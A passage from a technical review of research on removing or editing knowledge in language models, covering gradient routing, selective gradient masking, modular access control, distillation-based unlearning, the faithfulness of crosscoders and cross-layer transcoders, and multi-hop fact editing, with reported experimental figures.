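starting from D(L) = 1 at the loss. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for some connection, z can't change any weights through that connection. The model still computes its predictions in the usual way.

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers and train the model so that the unwanted text mainly changes those neurons. They then delete the neurons and briefly fine-tune the model to repair the damage. They tested this method, called gradient routing, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When every such story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data was the most durable method. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, though the model also got worse at other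 stories.

Routing can work even when some labels are missing because of an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the extra neurons respond to a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it. This reduces the error on that text, so the other weights have less to learn from it. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The tokens "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although they were not routed there.

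A test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model gave more mixed results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text, but by 1.94 on general web text. The effect became selective only after they repaired the model with general text and then retrained it on two biology documents. The remaining increase in loss was 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text.

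Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training then treats each article according to its label:

| Article | While the model predicts it | Weights that learn from it |
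|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | Reserved weights set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

The unlabelled group held 90% of the articles on other subjects, and any biology in them could be stored in the shared weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

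They measured how much unwanted knowledge remains after deletion in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

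In experiments on Wikipedia, they compared SGTM with RMU and two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 with the weak filter, and 350 with either the strict filter or SGTM. SGTM's model may have taken longer partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of the same general performance, it took about as long as the model trained with the weak filter.

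SGTM's general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, it matched an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. The figure for those subjects was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict filter.

Gradient routing and SGTM put a body of knowledge in a small, known set of weights, which is what supporters of the locate-and-edit view hope to find. Engineers choose these weights before training, so they don't have to search for them. In SGTM, the weights are spread across every layer. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change more of the shared weights, such as those in attention, the model kept more biology knowledge at a given level of general performance.

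Confining knowledge this tightly made the SGTM model poor at biology even before deletion, at the level of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser version had more reserved neurons and let biology also change the embeddings and some MLP weights. It reached the level of an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute, and deletion still brought it down to 12%. I take this as a sign that ordinary training would spread biology over far more than one head and 64 neurons per layer.

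In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues scaled the idea up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small separate MLP to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer can switch these modules on for trusted users and leave them out for everyone else. With full labels, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every model size, and one GRAM training run replaced five runs on filtered data.

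GRAM again had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabeled, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model without the relevant modules predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. The 60% partly reflects general language, which is much of what a model this size learns from any subject. When all the data was labeled, the simpler method of training on filtered data first and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject did about as well as GRAM.

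Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Like filtering, routing has to start with pretraining, so it can't help with an existing model. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models to use biological information that a user supplies in the prompt.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation starts from a finished model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it first to test whether unlearning could succeed by changing only a model's outputs.

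Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an oracle model on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, and trained a third model, starting from random weights, to do the same. All three models then gave nearly the same outputs. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the fine-tuned bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

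The bilingual model's weights must have kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. A test that compares only outputs therefore can't show that the knowledge has gone, even if they match an oracle's perfectly. This applies to the main TOFU score, on which TULIP did well.

There is usually no oracle to copy, so the researchers used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed the suppressed knowledge. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method doesn't require knowing where the knowledge was stored, because the student inherits none of the old weights.

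Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

θ = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 0.06 times a random number. The damage affects wanted and unwanted knowledge alike, but the teacher's outputs restore only the wanted part. A larger α made the result more durable and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the compute and with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

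Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's hazardous subjects but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. A developer who used more compute might do better, but would lose much of the saving over retraining.

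The result of distillation also depends on the teacher. After RMU, a model solved 62% of the wanted arithmetic problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% after a method that makes the model's answers maximally uncertain. Forgetting was also less durable in the RMU model's student. *DUET* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the student of a teacher badly damaged by aggressive unlearning forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. When the student copied that teacher only on the unwanted material, it forgot more, but it still did worse than a student whose teacher was given instructions in the prompt instead of having its weights changed.

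A developer can use distillation to replace a model already in service, but this can't change copies of the old weights that other people have downloaded.

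## Do cross-layer tools show the model's own structure?

A developer who uses distillation doesn't have to find where the knowledge is stored. A developer who edits an existing model still has to choose which layers to edit, and that choice is only as reliable as the tool that guides it. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) both describe features that span many layers. If the model really has such features, editing one layer will often leave part of a feature behind. But a tool's training could also produce these features when the model has none, and the developer would then be choosing layers based on false evidence.

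### Which layers a crosscoder feature reads

A crosscoder feature has a decoder vector for every layer, and researchers have usually judged how far the feature extends by the lengths of those vectors. In May 2026, Nicolaou and four co-authors compared this with a second measure. Both measures take a total over the layers and divide it by the largest single value. The first, norm coherence, uses the decoder lengths:

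(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖) / maxₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖.

The second, functional coherence, depends on what the encoder reads. The researchers replace one layer's activations with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers alone, and record by what fraction feature i's activation changes on average. If Sᵢ(l) is that fraction for layer l, the functional coherence is

(Sᵢ(1) + Sᵢ(2) + … + Sᵢ(L)) / maxₗ Sᵢ(l).

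Each measure runs from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to L, when all layers count equally. Suppose a crosscoder covers eight layers. Hiding layer 4 changes a feature's activation by 80%, hiding layer 5 changes it by 40%, and hiding any other layer changes it by 5%. The functional coherence is then (0.8 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.05) / 0.8, or about 1.9.

The crosscoders were trained on eight neighbouring middle layers in each of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, all from 2024 or earlier. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. So a typical feature had decoder vectors of similar length at all eight layers, but the crosscoder detected it mainly from one or two of those layers.

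These crosscoders were also poor dictionaries. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is an average over six classification tasks, each using the single feature that best separates the classes. A perfect score is 100. The last two rows show the researchers' own designs.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Probing score |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
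| Crosscoder with shared factors | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Crosscoder with shared factors and layer masking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder had the largest reconstruction error on all four models. In probing, it scored 13 to 18 points lower than the SAEs on the three larger models and slightly higher on GPT-2 Small. The reconstruction test puts the crosscoder at a disadvantage because it has about 64 active features per token to describe eight layers, while an SAE with the same settings has 64 for one layer. Lindsey and colleagues, who gave both methods the same total number of features, had found that the crosscoder reconstructed better.

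The first change, shared factors, ties the layers together. In a standard crosscoder, the encoder weights at layer 9 have no connection to those at layer 10. The new design builds every weight from three small matrices. For dimension j of the activations, feature i and layer l, the encoder weight is

E(j, i, l) = Tr(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the product. All features share the same Cₗ, so a training step that improves one feature at layer l also changes how the others read that layer. The decoder has the same form.

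The second change, layer masking, hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is hidden for about a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸). A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that read several.

Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with shared factors alone and roughly doubled when masking was added. The full method also found more features with a recognisable meaning. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified each feature by the tokens that activated it most. For Gemma-2-2B, it classified 405 features as semantic in the standard crosscoder and 3,319 in the new one, while features for surface patterns, such as digits or closing brackets, fell from 6,624 to 4,153. A feature for US states and cities had a functional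 coherence of 6.9 and one for words of regret and disgust had 7.0, compared with 1.0 for the digit feature.

The probing results don't fit well with the idea that meaningful features read many layers. The version without masking had the best probing score on all four models, yet its functional coherence stayed near 2 on Pythia-410M. The judge's counts cover only the standard crosscoder and the full method, so they don't show which of the two changes produced the extra semantic features.

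### What functional coherence measures

Functional coherence describes the crosscoder's encoder, which can read a persistent feature from any layer where it is present. Suppose one layer writes a feature with strength 1 and the residual stream carries it unchanged past all eight layers. One encoder might read it only at layer 4, and another might take an eighth of its activation from each layer. Both would compute an activation of 1, and with the same decoder they would reconstruct the same states. But functional coherence would be 1 for the first encoder and 8 for the second. Similarly, the masking experiment doubled functional coherence without changing anything in Pythia-410M.

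Cross-layer superposition can also give a low score. If layer 5 writes 0.6 of the Madrid direction and layer 6 writes 0.4, the encoder can read all of it from the state after layer 6. So neither a functional coherence of 2 nor a norm coherence of 7 establishes how many layers compute the feature.

Both measures describe only the crosscoder, so researchers would have to disable layers in the language model to find out which ones compute a feature. I would treat a crosscoder's decoder lengths as a guide to where a feature is visible, not as a list of layers to edit.

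### A two-step network and a one-step description

The features of a CLT are supposed to stand in for the model's computation, which is a stronger claim than the one made for a crosscoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tested this claim on a network with hand-set weights, so its computation was already known.

The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It has no attention, only two MLP layers that add their outputs to a residual stream:

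| Layer | Neuron | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| First | e = ReLU(a − b − 1) | a is true and b is false |
| First | f = ReLU(b − a − 1) | b is true and a is false |
| First | g = ReLU(c − d − 1) | c is true and d is false |
| First | h = ReLU(d − c − 1) | d is true and c is false |
| Second | i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | both XORs are true |

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0. The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the answer each have their own direction in the stream, so there is no superposition. The circuit is multi-step because the second layer depends on the first layer's output.

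The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

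The CLT had in effect learned a lookup table from inputs to answers, because its first-layer features can write directly to the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can't do this, because its second-layer features must predict that layer's output from that layer's input. The PLT also reconstructed everything perfectly, and its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

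The two descriptions predict different results for an edit. If an engineer erases e, f, g and h from the stream between the layers, the real network can never output "true", because i becomes ReLU(−1), which is zero. The PLT predicts this correctly. The CLT wrongly predicts that the edit won't change the answer, because in its description the first layer has already determined it.

Some readers questioned how much this matters if the CLT always predicts the output correctly. One suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful description is a problem only when it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.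 Another reader thought a faithful one-layer CLT might be possible here, and Lange replied that a description with one step can't be faithful to a circuit with two.

I think Lange's stricter standard is right for knowledge removal. Editing a model changes its internal steps, so two mechanisms that produce the same output for every input can still respond differently to the same edit.

### Why training favours the shortcut

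The shortcut incurs a smaller sparsity penalty because the CLT's penalty depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. If each vector has length 1, a feature that writes to nine layers has a joint length of 3, whereas nine single-layer features have a total length of 9.

Some CLTs have no such penalty and only limit the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. Either way, the CLT already needs some active features at the first layer to explain that layer's output. Training can then reduce the total number of active features by having those same features predict later layers' outputs too.

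Hansen, who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models, tried to fix this by penalising the sum of the lengths, but saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. The tanh in the usual penalty may explain why. With its constant set to 1, the penalty on the nine-layer feature is tanh(3), or 0.995, under the joint length and tanh(9), or almost 1, under the sum. The total penalty on nine separate features is 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9, either way. Because the tanh caps the penalty on any one feature, changing the input to the tanh can't remove much of the nine-layer feature's advantage.

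Lange and colleagues also suggest, but had not tested, letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would cut the number of decoders from about 3,200 to 400, so training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within those five layers.

Lookup tables are limited by how quickly they grow. The toy network has only four winning combinations, but with ten XORs instead of two it would have 1,024. A table would need a feature for each, far more than the 21 neurons that a two-step network needs. The toy result proves that a perfect reconstruction can skip a step, but in a language model the shortcut may often require too many features to learn.

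### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence for language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers at every layer. The model's activations alone therefore don't explain the imbalance.

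They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B (2024) and added up, layer by layer, how much the features contributed to the most likely next token. With PLTs, the running total rose in a roughly straight line from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, almost all the contribution came from the first two layers.

Much of that difference would appear even if the CLT were faithful, because it merges the copies of a persistent feature into one early feature, as in the Copenhagen example. We can't tell from the totals whether the CLT legitimately merged copies or skipped a step.

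The newest comparable result, from a larger model, shows a weaker tendency. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and the number of active features peaked near the middle, at 14.4 per token in layer 16. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). The first few layers were an exception, with 13.8 active features in layer 3 although its output was easy to predict. The researchers give the same explanation, that early features can write to all later layers with little penalty. Their CLT may take some shortcuts, but most of its activity is not in the first layers.

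### Two accounts of a memorised licence

Lange and colleagues found a case where the choice of tool completely changes the explanation. The MIT License, a short text included with a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features at the word "or" combine to produce that prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" or "install". On this account, the model continues the list using ordinary grammar, and memorisation adds a small correction that selects the right verb.

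The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but it connects mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify particular tokens or are active on all text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. If this graph is right, the model looks up the answer from the exact words of the licence.

They then tested the verb-list features on other text. The features were active where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Weakening the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". Doing the same with an invented licence shifted the predictions to words like "publishing" and "printing", so the effect doesn't depend on the memorised text.

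This is good evidence that the verb-list direction influences the output and that the CLT left out something useful. It is weaker evidence that the model computes the feature as a separate step on the way to "sell". The researchers acknowledge that the model might instead use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. One reader thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic and that more case studies were under way.

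An engineer who wants the model to forget the licence would make different edits depending on which account is right. If the CLT's account is right, disabling the early lookup features should remove the prediction. If the PLTs' account is right, the engineer should target the small correction instead and leave the verb-list features alone, because they handle general grammar.

### Why per-layer transcoders can't settle it

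A PLT can also describe a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When 5% of the training data was a single repeated point, with its first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, the transcoder learned a feature for that exact point, even though the network treats it like any other. The sparsity penalty favored this feature because it could represent the point with one active feature instead of three.

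The licence may well appear many times in the training data of either kind of transcoder, so a feature for its exact wording could come from the model's memorisation or from the transcoder's own.

Olah tried to fix this with Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, the first output depends only on the first input. With the memorised feature, it also depends on the second and third, so penalising the difference between the two Jacobians discourages the feature. In the toy example, this penalty largely removed the feature. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because superposition adds many small derivatives that no single feature should explain.

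Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder and MLP Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B and found that features that nearly copied single neurons accounted for most of the agreement. At one layer, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 had a match. Most features in a large dictionary therefore depend on the training run, which makes it risky to base an edit on a single feature.

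A transcoder can also match the model under one test condition but not another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a 67-million-parameter model with transcoders they had trained to preserve the model's final output. They tested the transcoders both on the original model's states (clean states) and on states that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful replacement should do about equally well on both. But per-layer transcoders trained on clean states raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 on clean states and by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could build up. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Transcoders trained with the errors present also failed on clean states, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors.

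Most published transcoders learn to reconstruct each MLP's output, so they may be less prone to this. The result is mainly a reason not to judge a replacement by how well it preserves the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose splitting the model's weights instead, with a successor to attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions and when they replaced one MLP at a time. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, but the pieces this method produces are parts of the real weights, which are what an engineer needs to edit. The method is still fragile. When the researchers searched long enough for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to switch on or off, the output became useless.

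Steering experiments can mislead in a similar way. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used features from several open CLTs to push small models towards a chosen rhyme. For the same rhyme on Qwen3-0.6B, one CLT multiplied the probability of the chosen word by 33,860 and another by 5.4. Part of the gap may come from the choice of feature, since swapping a single feature could change the effect by a similar amount. If steering with a CLT feature has no effect, the CLT may be at fault, and the model may still use the concept.

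### Breaking the handoff

When tools disagree, only an experiment on the model can resolve the disagreement. Lange and colleagues propose one that distinguishes cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit. It blocks the earlier of two layers' output from reaching the later one, but still lets that output reach everything after them.

Take layers 5 and 6 again, and leave out attention and normalisation. Layer 6 normally adds m₆(x + m₅(x)) to the stream. In the test it adds m₆(x) instead, and m₅(x) stays in the stream for layer 7 and beyond. With the invented Madrid numbers, the possible results are:

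| Arrangement | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 normally writes | Layer 6 writes with the handoff broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer superposition | 0.6 of "Madrid" | 0.4 of "Madrid" | 0.4 of "Madrid" |
| Amplification | 0.6 of "Madrid" | 0.4 of "Madrid" | Nothing |
| Multi-step circuit | "The country Spain" | "Madrid" | Nothing |

Ablating layer 5 altogether would be harder to interpret, because it also removes layer 5's own contribution to the result. Breaking only the handoff keeps that contribution, so any loss must come from layer 6. The last two rows give the same result, but layers 5 and 6 write the same direction in amplification and different directions in a multi-step circuit.

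In the XOR network, hiding e, f, g and h from the second layer breaks the handoff, and the answer disappears. This test was easy because each value had its own direction. In a language model, layer 5 writes many features at once, and hiding all of them from layer 6 would disrupt computations unrelated to Madrid. A researcher would have to hide only the relevant direction, but it overlaps with others and is usually found using one of the tools being tested. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists how to reliably detect unfaithful CLT explanations as an open question.

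If the test worked on a real fact, an engineer could use the result to decide how many layers to edit. If layer 6 still writes its share of "Madrid", layers 5 and 6 both need editing. If it writes nothing, editing layer 5 should be enough for that prompt, though the model may retrieve the fact through other layers when the question is worded differently.

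## Is the same fact retrieved at different depths for different questions?

An edit that works for one prompt may fail for another that needs the same fact. Rewording the question is a mild test, because "What is Spain's capital?" still names Spain, so the model can look up the answer in the same early layers. A multi-hop question is a harder test. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

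As with the earlier question about Cervantes, the model has to work out "Spain" first, and by then the computation may already be past the edited layers. An answer of "Hartford" suggests that the edit took effect, "Madrid" suggests that the old fact is still available, and any other city suggests that a step failed.

### Where the model works out "Spain"

Researchers call the entity that links the two facts, here Spain, the bridge. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 with 28 layers. They applied the logit lens to the last token of questions the model could answer. In two-hop questions, the bridge was most visible in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. In direct questions, no such peak came before the answer.

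To check that the model uses the bridge, they altered the state at the last token so that the logit lens no longer showed the bridge. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer, while suppressing an unrelated token had no clear effect. When they altered only the MLP outputs, the effect appeared in layers 17 to 21, but they measured it at the altered layer rather than in the model's final output, so this is weaker evidence about which MLPs supply the answer.

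Causal tracing had placed recall for direct questions in layers 3 to 8 of the same model. Zhang and colleagues edited only those layers, using PMET, which computes its weight changes much as MEMIT does, and then asked two-hop questions. The model answered 64.3% correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain, as the capital of Spain does in "the mayor of the capital city of Spain", but 2.9% when it came second. Before the edit, the model answered 41.7% of that second group correctly with the original facts.

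Newer models show the same split. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, another method that edits early MLPs, on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models answered 30 to 58% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed only the first fact, and 6 to 12% when it changed only the second. By contrast, *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that WISE, which adds new weights at a late layer, did worse when the edited fact came first.

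### Adding a deeper edit

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, follows the shallow edit with a second edit that uses a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The second edit changes the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 so that the state at the prompt's last token leads to "Hartford".

The table covers tests of IFMET on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about altered facts. It includes only questions in which the altered facts come at the end of the chain. "Written reasoning" means the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering.

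| GPT-J | New answer | Old answer | New answer, written reasoning | Old answer, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 44.3% | 7.8% | 47.3% |
| Shallow edit (PMET) | 6.5% | 41.9% | 11.9% | 43.2% |
| Shallow and deep edits (IFMET) | 33.4% | 24.3% | 35.2% | 26.3% |

The shallow edit changed almost nothing on these questions. The deeper one made a large difference, but the model still gave the old answer about a quarter of the time.

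The results with written reasoning are hard to explain by depth alone. Once the model has written that Picasso is a citizen of Spain, the next step is a direct question about Spain, which the shallow edit should handle. But GPT-J gave the old answer to 43.2% of the questions. This may be partly because GPT-J is poor at written reasoning and some of the questions involve several altered facts.

On a smaller set of questions, Zhang and colleagues varied the parts of the method. The shallow edit alone scored 15.9% and the full method 28.4%. The score was 17.7% when the deep edit used the direct question as its prompt, and 15.1% when both edits were shallow but the second used the two-hop prompt. The gain therefore depended on both the deeper layers and a prompt in which the model has to infer Spain. But the full method also left fewer neighbouring facts unchanged, with the share falling from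 78.6% to 69.9%.

IFMET brought a similar gain on Llama-2-7B, from 16.4% to 28.4%. Yao and colleagues then reimplemented it for two newer models. On a version of MQuAKE, it scored 36.5% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 10.0% for MEMIT, and 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 9.6%. *ACE* (2025) describes the late lookup in more detail. According to *ACE*, neurons that respond to the bridge activate, over a series of layers, the neurons that hold the answer.

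### Writing the same fact into six layers

He and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which they call redundant editing, on GPT-J. They used ROME, which makes a rank-one update to a single MLP matrix, to write the same new fact into several layers. The two middle columns show accuracy on two-hop questions.

| Edited layers | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
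| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0 |

A single late edit helps a little when the edited fact comes second, but late edits also work poorly when the prompt is reworded. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Putting copies in six layers gives the model more chances to retrieve the new fact after it has worked out the bridge but before the keys have changed too much.

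Specificity, measured on a separate set of facts, is the percentage of similar subjects for which the model still prefers the true answer. A score of 17.0 means the model prefers the new answer for the other 83%. For example, if the edit had moved the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model would place most other Emirati landmarks in Spain too. The model's text also became much more repetitive.

The trade-off probably arises because the edits add up. MEMIT splits one change across several layers, but redundant editing computes each edit separately and applies them all at full strength. If one edit moves a neighbouring subject's output 5% of the way to the new answer, six similar edits could move it about 30%.

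This leakage also makes the 39.8% hard to interpret. When the edited fact comes second, the inserted answer is the correct answer to the whole question, so a model that says "Spain" in response to almost anything related will score well without chaining any facts. When the edited fact comes first, the correct answer is something else, and editing six layers gave a lower score than editing layer 5 alone. In that case, the model gave the inserted answer to 29 of the 52 questions it would have answered correctly if the inserted answer had not been available. Leakage can't fully explain the 39.8%, though, because the five-layer edit had almost the same specificity and scored 14.5 points lower.

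### An old copy, or a new fact out of reach

The model may still answer "Madrid" to the Picasso question because deeper layers have their own copy of the old fact, which the edit didn't change. Or there may be no second copy, and the edit put "Hartford" where the second hop can't reach it, so the unchanged part of the same weights would still supply "Madrid".

The logit-lens results seem to be evidence for a second copy, because layers 3 to 8 can't have used "Spain" to look up the capital if it appears only around layer 15. But those results describe the last token, and the bridge can appear at an earlier layer elsewhere in the prompt. On average, in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, Yao and colleagues first detected the bridge at layer 6.3, at the end of the phrase that describes it. It reached the last token at layer 13.2, and the answer appeared there at layer 18.8.

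An early layer could therefore look up "Madrid" at the end of "the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship". The edit might fail to change this lookup because an inferred Spain produces a different key from the written word. Yao and colleagues describe an edit as a gate that opens only for the edited subject's representation. The gate would stay closed if the model inferred "Spain" too late, or if it inferred "Spain" in time but represented it too differently from the written word.

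IFMET's success doesn't settle the question either, because edits can work in layers that didn't supply the original fact. A deep edit could override "Madrid" even if an early layer had supplied it.

A more direct test would insert the state for "Spain" into the edited model just above the edited layers. If the model then answered "Madrid", the layers above the edit must be able to supply that answer. Shi ran a related test on unedited models, inserting a state for the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, insertions in layers 2 to 10 of 28 raised accuracy on the second hop from 6% to 20%. Naming the entity in the question gave 34%. The effect gradually disappeared as the insertion moved to later layers. This is some evidence against a complete copy of each fact in the late layers, although information from the original state may already have reached later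 tokens before those layers.

Shi also tested edited models, using questions in which the edit changed the first fact. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, the model has to use the new fact as an intermediate step, so it can't answer correctly by repeating "Japan". After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% of the same questions with the original facts. The fine-tuning had changed weights in every layer, so the lower accuracy wasn't caused by leaving some layers unedited.

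Shi then replaced the bridge's state with the state the original model has when it reads "This is about Japan". On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a fill-in version of these questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The model could still perform the second hop, but the edit hadn't supplied the new country in a form it could use. When Shi trained the models to produce that state at the bridge, they answered 62–71% of the questions correctly.

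This is strong evidence for the out-of-reach explanation when the edited fact comes first, but it doesn't explain the Picasso case, where the edited fact comes second. For such questions, Shi found that models given ordinary fine-tuning on direct statements were already 81 to 89% accurate. Training every layer may have reached a lookup that shallow edits miss. Leakage may also have contributed, since the fine-tuned models kept only 26 to 42% of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation.

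### Inserting a fact and removing one

Removing a fact only requires that no question can retrieve the old answer, while inserting one requires that every kind of question that needs the new answer can retrieve it. A low score for "Hartford" is therefore not evidence that removal failed. Removal should be judged by the old answer's score in the IFMET table, which fell from 44.3% to 41.9% after the shallow edit and to 24.3% after both edits.

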